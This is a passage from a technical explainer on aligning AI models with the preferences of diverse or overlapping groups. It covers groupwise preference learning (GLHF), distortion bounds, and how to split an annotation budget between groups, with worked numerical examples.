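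To simulate minority labels, Zhang and colleagues reversed 20% of the choices at random. Ordinary DPO then scored 0.00 on ImageReward, an automated measure of image quality, and Adaptive-DPO scored 0.34. With the original labels, the scores were 0.16 and 0.43. The gain was smaller for SDXL, a larger image generator, whose score rose from 0.87 to 0.95.

Random reversals are a poor model of a minority group because they contain no consistent preference to learn. The researchers acknowledge that real minority labels are distributed differently, and they report gains on the original data too. But ImageReward and their other automated measures give an image the same score regardless of who is looking at it, so they couldn't detect a loss for people like the seven in the example.

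More data from a minority may not help it under Adaptive-DPO, which can keep discounting a group's choices for as long as they conflict with the pattern the model has learned from the majority. With shrinkage, by contrast, w rises toward 1 as a group supplies more comparisons, even if its preferences remain unusual. Adaptive-DPO also uses no group labels, so it cannot check whether a group's members consistently agree with one another, which would suggest a shared preference rather than mistakes.

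## What changes when groups overlap or can receive different responses?

Most of the guarantees so far apply when each person belongs to one group and everyone gets the same policy. But people belong to several groups, and an assistant with information about its users can answer them differently. In the example with responses A, B and C, the best compromise was B, which gave both groups 1/2. If each user's group is known, the assistant can give A to the first group and C to the second, and both groups get 1.

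### The smallest group depends on how groups are drawn

K overlapping groups can divide a population into as many as 2^K intersections, one for each combination of memberships. Suppose each group contains half the population, memberships are unrelated, and there are 10,000 comparisons. Every group then has about 5,000 comparisons regardless of K, but the number in each intersection falls by about half with each added group. The last column uses the earlier approximation 1/√n.

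| Groups | Intersections | Comparisons per intersection | Standard error of an intersection's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5,000 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,250 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 32 | 312 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.32 |

Intersections of small groups have even less data. PRISM has 60 participants who were born in Asia and 21 who are non-binary. If the two characteristics were unrelated, we would expect fewer than one of its 1,500 participants to have both.

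Averages over broad groups can hide poor outcomes at their intersections, so a developer can't simply ignore the intersections. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that approves only black men and white women. It approves half of all men, women, black people and white people, but no black women. The same can happen with group values. If a policy gives young women and older men a value of 1 and everyone else 0, its maximin welfare is 0.5 when the groups are women, men, young people and older people, but 0 when the groups are the four intersections.

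People who belong to two groups may also want something that neither group as a whole wants. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) draws on the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's argument that such people's experiences can differ from those of people who share only one of their identities.

No method can protect every conceivable group. Kearns and colleagues point out that a critic can always define a group afterwards as the people a classifier got wrong. The developer therefore has to name the groups, or at least a limited family of them, in advance.

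### Multigroup learning

The goal of multigroup learning is to find one predictor that does nearly as well on every named group as the best predictor for that group alone. Overlap makes this difficult because someone in two groups with different best predictors still gets only one prediction. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, point out that it is not obvious that any predictor can meet this goal when groups overlap.

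*Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (Blum and Lykouris, 2019) offers one solution. Each group has its own prediction rules, called experts, which are used only when the current person belongs to that group and "sleep" otherwise. The algorithm combines the active experts and gives more weight to those that predict well. Its extra loss per group member, compared with the group's best expert, is of order √(log N / T_g), where N is the number of experts and T_g is the number of people seen from the group.

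*Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021) adapts this method to a fixed dataset. With n_g examples from group g, a finite set H of predictors and a finite set G of groups, the extra loss is at most of order √(log(|H|·|G|) / n_g). Training on the group alone would give a bound of order √(log|H| / n_g). With a million predictors and 1,000 groups, handling all the groups together makes the bound 22% larger.

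*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) covers infinite families of groups. If the groups are all combinations of *a* attributes, each person can belong to 2^*a* of them, but the required number of examples grows roughly in proportion to *a*. It also grows in inverse proportion to the share of the rarest group that the guarantee covers. Adding groups therefore requires few extra examples unless the new groups are rare.

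*Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) explains that when every group has a predictor that never errs, the error falls faster, as 1/n_g instead of 1/√n_g. That condition fails under Bradley–Terry because people's choices are partly random.

### Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) apply this approach to preference data with a method called Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF). They consider a single prompt with m candidate responses. T people drawn at random from the population each compare two of the responses once, and the developer knows which of K groups each person belongs to. Everyone must belong to at least one group, which the developer can easily ensure by including a group that contains the whole population.

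The learned policy assigns a lottery, meaning a probability for each response, to each combination of group memberships. Every lottery must stay within a distance τ of a reference lottery, such as the original model's. The distance is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With four responses, a uniform reference and τ = 0.5, the policy can raise one response's probability from 25% to at most 73%.

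GLHF keeps a lottery and a weight for each group. When a person arrives, GLHF mixes the lotteries of that person's groups in proportion to the groups' weights and learning rates. The person then compares two responses, and GLHF uses the result to update every group they belong to. A comparison by a woman under 35 counts as evidence about women, about under-35s and about the whole population, so GLHF doesn't have to split the data into intersections.

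Suppose there are three responses and two groups, women and under-35s, with equal weights and learning rates. The lottery for women is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the one for under-35s is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). A woman under 35 gets the average of the two, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). She compares response 1 with response 3 and picks response 3.

In the active version of the method, the winner's score is the loser's probability divided by the sum of the two probabilities, here 0.4/0.7 = 0.57. The loser's score is the negative of the winner's probability divided by the same sum, here −0.3/0.7 = −0.43. An unlikely response therefore gets a large score when it wins. Both groups' lotteries shift probability from response 1 to response 3.

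Each group's weight changes according to how well its lottery did. The lottery for women scores 0.1 × 0.57 − 0.6 × 0.43 = −0.2, and the lottery for under-35s scores +0.2. With a learning rate of 1/2, the highest GLHF allows, the weight for women falls by 10% and the weight for under-35s rises by 10%. The next woman under 35 gets a mixture with 55% of the weight on the lottery for under-35s. After all T comparisons, the final policy is the average of the policies from every round.

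The mixture always scores zero. In this case its score is 0.3 × 0.57 − 0.4 × 0.43, which is zero up to rounding. A group's lottery that keeps outscoring the mixture gains weight, but the total weight of all groups stays almost constant. This limits how far any group's lottery can outperform the policy its members receive. The design follows *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret* (Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, 2023), which runs a separate learner for each group and combines them.

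### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee limits the policy's exploitability for each group. Exploitability is measured using the single lottery that does best against the policy among the group's members. It equals that lottery's average chance of winning a comparison with the policy minus its average chance of losing. An exploitability of 0.1 means that no single lottery beats the policy by more than 55% to 45% among the group's members. Exploitability can be negative, because a policy that treats members differently may beat every fixed lottery.

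Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the exploitability for every group k is at most of order

√( (m − 1)(1 + τ + log(K/δ)) / (T·p_k) )

where p_k is the group's share of the population. This leaves out a term that grows as log log T. The product T·p_k is the expected number of people from the group, including those who also belong to other groups.

The bound for a single collective policy uses the smallest group's number of comparisons for everyone, but here each group's bound depends on its own share. In the running example, group C's 100 comparisons would no longer limit the guarantee for group A, which has 9,000. Group C gains much less, because its bound still depends on those 100 comparisons. GLHF does not assume shared features or pull estimates toward the average, so it cannot use data from people outside group C to predict the group's preferences.

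The number of groups affects the bound far less than a group's size does. At the sample size of the coffee experiment described below, going from 6 groups to 1,000 makes the main term of the bound only 45% larger. A developer can therefore add intersections as separate groups without making the other groups' bounds much larger. But an intersection with 1% of a group's members has a bound ten times as large as that group's.

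The explicit constants make the bound very loose at realistic sample sizes. With the coffee experiment's roughly 3,030 training comparisons and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.85 for the whole population and 2.55 for people aged 45 or over, the smallest group. Exploitability cannot exceed 1, so the bound for that group is uninformative. Lowering it to 0.1 would require about 190,000 people aged 45 or over, all comparing responses to the same prompt.

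### The loss that more comparisons cannot remove

The response that wins most comparisons may not have the highest average reward, because a choice doesn't show how strongly the person prefers it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss as distortion, the average reward under the best policy divided by the average reward under the learned one. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 2 means the learned policy achieves half the best possible average reward.

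They assume that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with a parameter β, which multiplies the reward difference inside the logistic function. A higher β makes choices more consistent. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

in every case, even with unlimited data. The table shows this factor alongside how often a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0.

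| β | Chance of picking the better response | Distortion factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.02 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 5.00 |

The factor grows because consistent choices reveal less about how strong a preference is. If people always pick the response they prefer, a slight preference leads to the same choices as a strong one.

The proof uses a minority with strong preferences and a majority with weak ones. For example, let β be 4, and suppose 17% of people value response S at 1 and all other responses at 0. The remaining 83% value S at 0 and every other response at 0.1. S has an average reward of 0.17, about twice the 0.083 of any other response. In a comparison with S, the minority picks S 98% of the time and the majority picks it 40% of the time, which averages to 50% across the population. All other pairs are also tied. The comparisons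 therefore don't distinguish S from the other responses, and with many candidates a method will rarely choose it by luck.

Two comparisons per person could reveal the pattern. If each person compares S with two other responses, and their two choices are independent given their tastes, about 30% pick S both times, compared with 25% if everyone were indifferent. Gölz and colleagues note that a sufficiently elaborate method might exploit such correlations, but prove that the limit still applies to a wide class of standard methods. Measuring how long people take to choose may also help. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), it makes it possible to recover the average preference of a mixed population without labels.

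Nash Learning from Human Feedback (NLHF) looks for a lottery that no other permitted lottery beats on average, and it achieves the best possible factor for a single lottery that serves everyone. Standard RLHF can do much worse when the policy has to stay near a reference, with a distortion that grows exponentially in β. Brodkey and colleagues cite a later result by Oko and colleagues that capping the fitted rewards reduces the distortion to a multiple of β, at least when both responses in each comparison come independently from the reference.

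GLHF extends the NLHF guarantee to every named group at once. Each group's value is at least 1/D times the best value it could get from a fixed lottery, minus 2ε_k/β, where D is the distortion factor and ε_k is the bound on exploitability. More comparisons reduce only the 2ε_k/β term. Brodkey and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on D in the worst case if group membership reveals nothing about people's tastes.

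Informative groups do much better. Let the residual be the average reward members would get if each received their own favourite response, minus the average they get from the group's best single lottery. With enough data, GLHF loses at most (D − 1) times this residual. Suppose β is 4, the best lottery gives a group 0.70, and giving each member their favourite would average 0.75. The general guarantee is then 0.34, while the residual-based guarantee is 0.65. If all members have the same favourite and the policy is free to always choose it, the loss is zero.

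In the example with response S, labelling the 17% as a group would solve the problem, since the members of each group would then agree on what they like. Narrower groups tend to agree more but have fewer comparisons. Because GLHF allows groups to overlap, a developer can include a broad group and the narrower groups within it, and each gets a guarantee based on its own size and agreement.

### Two experiments

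Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings so they could simulate comparisons and then measure the rewards directly. Their first dataset was the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which 3,744 people rated all four coffees from 1 to 5. They set aside 375 people to help choose the groups and used the other 3,369 for the experiment. The groups were the whole sample, people aged 45 or over, women, people with limited coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home.

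The second dataset was synthetic. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, rated six answers, two of them false, to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. Combining the ratings produced 1,497 artificial respondents, again in six overlapping groups.

Each training respondent supplied one comparison, which matched their ratings except when those ratings tied. The researchers trained on nine-tenths of the respondents, tested on the rest, and repeated this over 100 splits of the data. The table gives the highest group distortion in each run, averaged over all runs.

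| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF, active sampling | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF, passive sampling | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| GLHF with one group for everyone, active sampling | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every response equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Most of the advantage over NLHF comes from using the groups, since GLHF with only one group did almost as badly as NLHF. In the coffee experiment, both methods that ignored the groups did worse for the worst-off group than serving the four coffees at random. They raised the average for the whole sample but lowered it for several subgroups. Random answers did badly in the second experiment because a third of them were false.

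On the coffee data, Brodkey and colleagues gave the policies more freedom to depart from the uniform lottery by raising τ from 0.05 to 1. GLHF's worst-group distortion fell from 1.11 to 1.07 while NLHF's got worse, widening the gap between them. A likely reason is that the common lottery moved toward the majority's favourites, which women, older people and people with less expertise tended not to share.

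The results also held with moderately noisy choices. At β = 4, worst-group distortion on coffee was 1.09 for GLHF with active sampling and 1.27 for NLHF. But at β = 0.5, GLHF with passive sampling scored 1.125, no better than choosing coffees at random, which scored 1.122. At that noise level the unavoidable factor is only 1.02, so most of the remaining loss is probably sampling error.

Neither experiment tested a real shortage of data. The smallest coffee group made up 14% of the sample and supplied about 435 training comparisons. Each group in the second experiment contained at least about half of the respondents. The synthetic setup also favoured GLHF, because the researchers built the groups from the same attributes that defined the personas. The researchers chose some groups because those groups' preferences differed from the average, and they had explored the coffee data beforehand.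 They did not compare GLHF with other methods that use group membership, such as a separate lottery for each intersection.

### Active and passive sampling

In passive sampling, GLHF picks each pair of responses at random. In active sampling, it draws one response from its current lottery for that person and the other at random from the remaining responses. This concentrates comparisons on responses the policy is likely to use.

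In theory, passive sampling needs about m/2 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee when there are m candidate responses, because the factor m − 1 in the bound becomes m(m − 1)/2. That is twice as many for four responses and 50 times as many for 100.

Active sampling reduced worst-group distortion only slightly, by 0.012 on coffee and 0.029 on the answers about the sky. In the second experiment, active sampling needed 674 comparisons to match what passive sampling achieved with about 1,350. The experiments had only four and six candidates, so they could not test the prediction for large m.

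### When different responses are not an option

GLHF can be trained and used only when each user's groups are known. In the coffee experiment, for example, people who didn't report their gender belonged to the group for the whole sample but to no group defined by gender. A real system would have to treat such users the same way or guess their groups, and the theorem doesn't cover wrong guesses.

Some decisions also have to be the same for everyone. A town that uses a language model to draft a public notice needs one text, and a developer may want the same rules on dangerous requests for all users. In these cases, GLHF's guarantees for separate groups no longer apply, and the developer has to choose one collective policy.

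The theory also covers one prompt at a time. The linear reward models in earlier sections can apply what they learn from one prompt to another, but GLHF would need new comparisons for each prompt. It assumes a fixed list of candidate responses, whereas a language model can produce an enormous number of them.

Even when GLHF applies, a guarantee for a group covers only the average over its members. Brodkey and colleagues give an example in which everyone values one response at 1 and another at 0. A third of people belong only to group 1, a third only to group 2, and a third to both. If a policy gives the good response only to people in both groups, groups 1 and 2 each average 1/2, a distortion of 2. The population averages only 1/3, a distortion of 3, and everyone who belongs to just one group gets nothing. Including the whole population as a group would give it its own guarantee, but protecting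 the people in only one group would require naming them as groups too.

Distortion also compares each group with its own best attainable value, so a low figure doesn't mean groups are equally well off. One group could have a value of 0.2 and another 0.9, both with a distortion of 1. The ratio also depends on the zero point of the reward scale, which can't be determined from comparisons. A group that gets 0.4 when it could have had 0.5 has a distortion of 1.25. If the developer adds 1 to all the group's rewards, the same shortfall gives a distortion of 1.07.

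## How should a fixed annotation budget be divided between groups?

A developer with a fixed budget should usually shift some comparisons from the largest group to the smallest, because an extra comparison reduces error most where data are scarce. In the running example, groups A, B and C supply 9,000, 900 and 100 comparisons, and the standard error of each group value is 1/√n, where n is the group's number of comparisons. Moving 100 comparisons from A to C raises A's error by 0.6% and cuts C's by 29%. How many to move in total depends on which error the developer most wants to reduce.

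### The best split for each aim

One aim is to make the largest group error as small as possible. Suppose group m's error with n_m comparisons is c_m/√n_m, where c_m is larger for groups with poorer coverage. If one group's error exceeds the others, moving comparisons to that group lowers the maximum. The best split therefore makes all the errors equal by giving each group a share proportional to c_m². In the running example every c_m is 1, so each group supplies 3,333 comparisons and has an error of 0.017. If poor coverage doubled group C's c_m, that group would need two-thirds of the comparisons, and all three errors would be 0.024.

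Another aim is to estimate a single score that combines the group values. Let a_m be the weight of group m's value in the score, and let σ_m/√n_m be that value's standard error. If the groups' errors are independent, the variance of the score is the sum over groups of

a_m²σ_m² / n_m

One more comparison from group m reduces the variance by about a_m²σ_m²/n_m². At the best split, this reduction is the same for every group, so n_m is proportional to a_m·σ_m. Statisticians call this the Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper on survey sampling.

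Under Nash welfare, a_m is the sensitivity W/(M·v_m), so if every σ_m is the same, a group's share of the budget is proportional to 1/v_m. For the candidate policy, with values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, the best shares are about 16%, 21% and 63%. For a population-weighted mean, a_m is the group's share of the population, so if the three groups make up 90%, 9% and 1%, the formula gives the current split. Recruiting annotators at random is therefore the best way to estimate a population average, but it leaves large errors for the small groups.

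The Neyman allocation relies on independent errors partly cancelling. A developer who wants a guarantee that holds even when all the errors point the same way has to add up the groups' error bounds, a_m·c_m/√n_m. An extra comparison from group m then reduces the total in proportion to a_m·c_m/n_m^(3/2), so the total is smallest when n_m is proportional to (a_m·c_m)^(2/3). With population weights, this gives the groups 79%, 17% and 4% of the comparisons, so group C gets four times its share of the population.

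The table shows the standard error of each welfare score under four ways of splitting 10,000 comparisons. The maximin column gives group C's error because group C is the worst off under this policy.

| Split between A, B and C | Population-weighted mean | Equal-weight mean | Nash | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current (90%, 9%, 1%) | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.077 | 0.100 |
| Two-thirds rule (79%, 17%, 4%) | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.039 | 0.050 |
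| Equal | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.017 |
| Best for Nash (16%, 21%, 63%) | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.013 |

The two-thirds rule halves the Nash and maximin errors while raising the error of the population-weighted mean by less than 4%. An equal split raises that last error more, so that 10,000 comparisons estimate the population-weighted mean only about as accurately as 4,100 collected in proportion to population.

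The last row seems to beat the equal split on maximin, but only because group C is the worst off under this policy. Group A's error in that row is 0.025, and another candidate policy might leave A with the lowest value. The equal split is safer when the developer has many policies to compare and doesn't know which group each will serve worst.

A developer who already has the lopsided data could buy 900 more comparisons from group C and 100 more from group B, bringing both groups to 1,000. This would increase the size of the dataset by 10% and reduce the largest group error from 0.100 to 0.032.

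### Prices and recruitment

Comparisons from different groups rarely cost the same, so let k_m be the cost of one comparison from group m. Equal errors still require numbers of comparisons proportional to c_m², so a group with expensive comparisons takes a larger share of the budget. The Neyman numbers become proportional to a_m·σ_m/√k_m, and those from the two-thirds rule become proportional to (a_m·c_m/k_m)^(2/3).

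Suppose a comparison from group C costs four times as much as one from A or B, and the budget would cover 10,000 comparisons from group A alone. Splitting the comparisons equally gives 1,667 per group and an error of 0.024 for every group, with two-thirds of the money going to group C. The best split for Nash is 968 comparisons from A, 1,290 from B and 1,935 from C, which gives a Nash error of 0.020. This is higher than the 0.012 at equal prices, but about a quarter of the current error.

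Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) solve a similar problem in *Labels or Preferences?*, with two types of data instead of several groups. A developer can buy cheap pairwise preferences or expensive correct answers, and their method uses an initial labelled sample to find the mix that minimises variance within the budget. A higher price is a reason to buy less of one type of data, but not necessarily none, and the same is true of groups.

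Finding members of a small group can cost more than paying them to annotate. PRISM paid its participants £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, according to Kirk and colleagues. That is £10.50 per person, or about £15,750 for 1,500 people and £0.58 for each of the 27,172 conversation turns they rated. If a group makes up 1% of the people who sign up, a developer has to screen about 100 people to find one member. If each screening takes one minute, paid at the same rate, finding that member costs £15.

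The cost of finding an annotator affects how many comparisons each one should make. Let F be that cost, k the cost of a comparison, and ρ the correlation between answers from the same person. A given precision costs least when each annotator makes about √(F(1 − ρ)/(kρ)) comparisons. With ρ = 0.2, that is about 10 per annotator for a group that makes up 1% of the pool and 1 for a group that makes up 90%. After allowing for the correlation, the equivalent of one independent comparison costs about £5.80 from the small group and £0.75 from the large one.

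The formulas for shares also assume that the extra comparisons come from new people. If group C's original five annotators made all 3,333 comparisons in the equal split, their work would be equivalent to fewer than 25 independent comparisons at the same correlation. Group C's error would stay above 0.2, more than ten times the 0.017 in the table. At 20 comparisons per person, the equal split needs about 167 annotators from group C, and a small community may not have that many willing people.

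In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) add that targeted collection can burden a group with surveillance or bypass proper consent. They suggest that if a group's best share of the data is far above its share of the population, the developer should ask why, because a better model or better features might help the group more than extra data.

### Choosing shares before the values are known

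The Nash shares depend on the group values, which the comparisons are supposed to reveal. A natural solution is to run a small pilot, estimate these values, and use the estimates to divide the rest of the budget. Economists have studied the risks of this approach in experiments with a treatment group and a control group, where the Neyman allocation gives more participants to the group with more variable outcomes.

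Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can give less precise results than an equal split, however large the main study. This happens when the two groups' outcomes are about equally variable or when extreme outcomes are common. In the worst case, described by Yamin (2026) in *When and How to Pilot*, all of one group's pilot outcomes are identical, so its estimated variance is zero and the formula gives it no further observations.

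This problem could easily arise in small preference pilots. If 80% of a group prefers one response, five independent annotators from it have a 33% chance of all making the same choice.

An equal split is a much safer choice. Yamin notes that with two groups, its variance is at most twice the smallest possible. With three groups, the same calculation gives a limit of three times the smallest possible. In the running example, the equal split's Nash variance is 40% above the minimum, which makes the standard error 0.014 instead of 0.012.

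As a compromise, Yamin proposes building a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and using the midpoints in the Neyman formula. When the pilot is small, the intervals are wide and the split stays close to equal. In simulations based on four field experiments, using the pilot estimates directly, with 30 observations, gave an infinite average loss of precision in six of nine designs. The compromise was never more than 0.09 percentage points worse than an equal split. With 500 observations, it achieved 47% of the possible gain in a design with several strata, compared with 31% for the direct estimates.

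Estimating how variable each group's choices are brings little benefit for preference data. The standard deviation of a choice is 0.5 when a group is evenly divided and 0.4 when it splits 80 to 20. With one group of each kind, an equal split of the budget gives only 1.2% more variance than the best split. A pilot is more useful for estimating the group values, the coverage of the response pairs, the correlation within annotators and the cost of recruitment.

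Yamin's rule of thumb for the size of a pilot is n^(2/3), where n is the total budget. For 10,000 comparisons this gives about 460, or 155 from each of three groups, and a standard error of 0.08 for each group value. Suppose group C's true value is 0.2. If the pilot estimate is one standard error too low or too high, the resulting shares still give a Nash error of about 0.012. But if the estimate is 0.01, group C gets 97% of the comparisons and the Nash error rises to 0.028, about twice that of an equal split. Reserving a minimum share for every group prevents this with little loss of accuracy.

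### Does more data from a group help that group?

The formulas assume that a group's error depends only on its own comparisons. That is accurate if the developer fits a separate reward for each group, but not if the groups share part of a model. Rolf and colleagues proposed a more general formula for the loss of one group,

loss ≈ σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ

where n_g is the amount of data from the group and n is the total. The first term shrinks only with the group's own data, the second shrinks with anyone's data, and δ never shrinks. If p is the same for every group, the population's average loss is lowest when each group's share is proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ is its share of the population. Setting p to 1/2 gives the two-thirds rule. If σ is also the same for every group, a group with 1% of the population in the running example gets 7.4% of the data when p is 1, 3.9% when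 p is 1/2 and 2.0% when p is 0.2.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five prediction tasks, none of which involved preferences. When they trained a model to tell whether a pictured animal or vehicle moves by air or by land, p was about 1/2 for both groups, and the total amount of data had no measurable effect once the amount from the group itself was accounted for. In the other four tasks, p was between 0.02 and 0.21. When p is 0.2, halving the first term takes 32 times as much data from the group. For book reviews, online courses and income, the total amount of data mattered more than the amount from the group.

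They also held the size of the training set fixed and varied the groups' shares. The average loss hardly changed over a wide middle range of shares, while the losses of individual groups often changed a lot. A developer can therefore often help one group without raising the average loss much. Giving more weight to existing data from an under-represented group sometimes helped too, but less than starting with a well-balanced dataset.

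More data from other groups can also worsen a model's performance. Rolf and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier on 16,965 images from several studies, and 7,401 of them came from a single study that contained only benign lesions. When they left that study out, the classifier's score on patients from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

The fitted formula was not reliable enough to set precise shares. In a test on book reviews, Rolf and colleagues used a pilot of 2,500 reviews from each of two genres to choose the shares for a larger dataset. On average, this gave a lower worst-group loss than equal or population shares, without raising the average loss. But over ten repetitions, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new dataset of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for one of 40,000.

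Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, had the same difficulty in a later test and fitted straight lines instead. They fine-tuned classifiers on handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, varying one group's share of the data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total fixed. In the three real-world datasets, the fitted gain in a group's accuracy ranged from nothing to 14 percentage points. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not their images were in the fine-tuning data.

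The best predictor of the gain from balancing data between two groups was how far apart the groups were in the model's internal representations. When Alloula and colleagues adapted two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, but balancing by type of procedure or camera angle raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

They support this with a theorem stating that if the two groups' representations are nearly the same for each correct label, changing the groups' shares can't change one group's accuracy much unless overall accuracy changes too. As stated, this is true only if both groups have the same mix of labels. Suppose 99% of one group's labels are "yes", 99% of an equally large second group's are "no", and the representations carry no information. Always answering "yes" and always answering "no" both give 50% overall accuracy, but the first group's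 accuracy is 99% if the answer is always "yes" and 1% if it is always "no". The theorem does hold for balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight and is the measure in their main experiments.

This limits what the results imply for preferences. A lesion is malignant or benign whatever the patient's age, so a model can learn the rule from patients of any age. But two groups of annotators may choose opposite responses from the same pair, and then the model learns the wrong answer for the smaller group from the larger group's data. Alloula and colleagues warn against using their findings as an excuse not to invest in data for marginalised groups.

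*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) compares two ways of choosing human raters. It estimates how polite or offensive different age groups find a set of texts, using language model ratings corrected with a small number of human ratings. One method chose the human raters at random. The other started with a random sample, then favoured groups for which the language model's squared error seemed largest. The table shows the results for people aged 50 or over, the age group whose ratings the model predicted least accurately.

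| Task | Ratings from people 50+, random | Ratings from people 50+, targeted | Error for 50+, random | Error for 50+, targeted | Average error across three age groups, random | Average error across three age groups, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 9.2 | 12.2 | 13.6 | 11.2 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| Offensiveness | 21.6 | 25.8 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 6.0 |

The older group's error fell about as much as the square-root rule predicts. It fell to 11.2 percentage points for politeness, against a predicted 11.8, and to the predicted 5.2 for offensiveness. The average error for the other two groups roughly doubled in both tasks, which is more than the rule predicts, although each group lost only a few ratings. One possible reason is that unequal sampling requires the analyst to weight the ratings, which adds noise. Chance may also have contributed, since there were only 20 repetitions and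 so few ratings.

### Quotas in preference datasets

Recent datasets have used quotas mainly to balance the number of people in each group. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues set quotas outside the United Kingdom and the United States to recruit similar numbers from each world region, and balanced each country by gender where they could. They matched the British and American samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. The recruitment platform required at least 300 people for a matched sample, so these two countries make up about 40% of the participants. Despite the quotas, the dataset as a whole leans towards white, Western and educated people.

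A sample matched to the census represents each group in proportion to its share of the population. This suits estimates of the population average, but it includes few people from small groups. Kirk and colleagues found a related conflict when they used samples of 100 Americans to choose one language model for everyone. The whole population tended to rate the models chosen by all-white samples higher than those chosen by representative samples, but non-white participants were worse off with them.

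Community Alignment spent more on each annotator than PRISM did. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports hourly pay of $28 to $90, depending on education and country, and even the lowest rate is more than twice PRISM's. If annotators work equally fast and the groups are otherwise alike, the Neyman allocation would buy 44% fewer comparisons from annotators paid $90 an hour than from those paid $28. About 39% of the annotators fall outside the balanced subsets, so a developer who wants balance on age, gender and ethnicity has to set them aside or give them less weight.

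Balancing the number of annotators across groups doesn't balance the number of comparisons. When Agarwal and colleagues extracted training data from Community Alignment, keeping only prompts that annotators had written themselves, they got 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil. If error depended only on the number of rows, it would be 29% larger for Brazil than for India. Their own dataset, PLURAL, has almost the same number of rows for each country, 18,096 for India and 18,157 for Brazil. Under the same assumption, the two countries' errors would be nearly equal, but larger than with Community Alignment, by about 73% for India and 34% for Brazil.

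## What is gained by choosing each new comparison from what is already known?

Choosing each comparison based on earlier answers can save a lot of data if one predictor has to serve every group, but it saves little if each group needs its own reward. A fixed split divides the budget among groups before the developer knows which ones are hard to learn. In multi-distribution learning, the learner can instead draw another example from any group at any time. The aim is to find a single predictor that minimizes the error for the worst-predicted group.

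### The price of one shared predictor

Suppose there are k groups, and the predictor must come from a set of rules with VC dimension d. VC dimension is a measure of the set's flexibility: the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. For linear rules that use d features to predict which response wins, it equals d. The developer wants a predictor whose highest group error is within ε of the lowest that any single rule in the set can achieve.

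Learning a rule for one group takes roughly d/ε² examples, so drawing that many in advance from each of k groups takes kd/ε². Adaptive sampling needs only about (d + k)/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, because it gathers enough data to find a rule once instead of k times, and checking a rule takes far less data than finding one. With 100 comparisons from a group, the error rate of one given rule can be estimated with a standard error of at most 0.05, however many features the rule uses, whereas the data needed to find a rule grows with d.

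*On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2022) describes the procedure as a game between a learner, who picks the rule, and an opponent, who sets a weight for each group. The opponent raises the weights of groups that the current rule predicts badly. The learner then draws new examples from the weighted mixture of groups and adjusts the rule. One example from the mixture is enough to update the estimated loss of every rule, whereas updating the weights takes one from each group.

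For a finite list of rules, they proved a bound of the form (d + k)/ε², with the logarithm of the number of rules in place of d. For infinite sets, such as linear rules, their bound had an extra term of dk/ε. *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2023) gave a different bound and posed closing the gap as an open problem. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) solved it with a method that reuses earlier samples. At about the same time, *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng, 2023) nearly matched that rate with a different method. The table gives the bounds for d = 4,096, k = 100 and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

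| Method | Examples needed | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Equal samples fixed in advance | dk/ε² | 41 million |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | (d + k)/ε² + dk/ε | 4.5 million |
| Awasthi and colleagues | d/ε⁴ + k/ε² | 41 million |
| Zhang and colleagues | (d + k)/ε² | 0.42 million |

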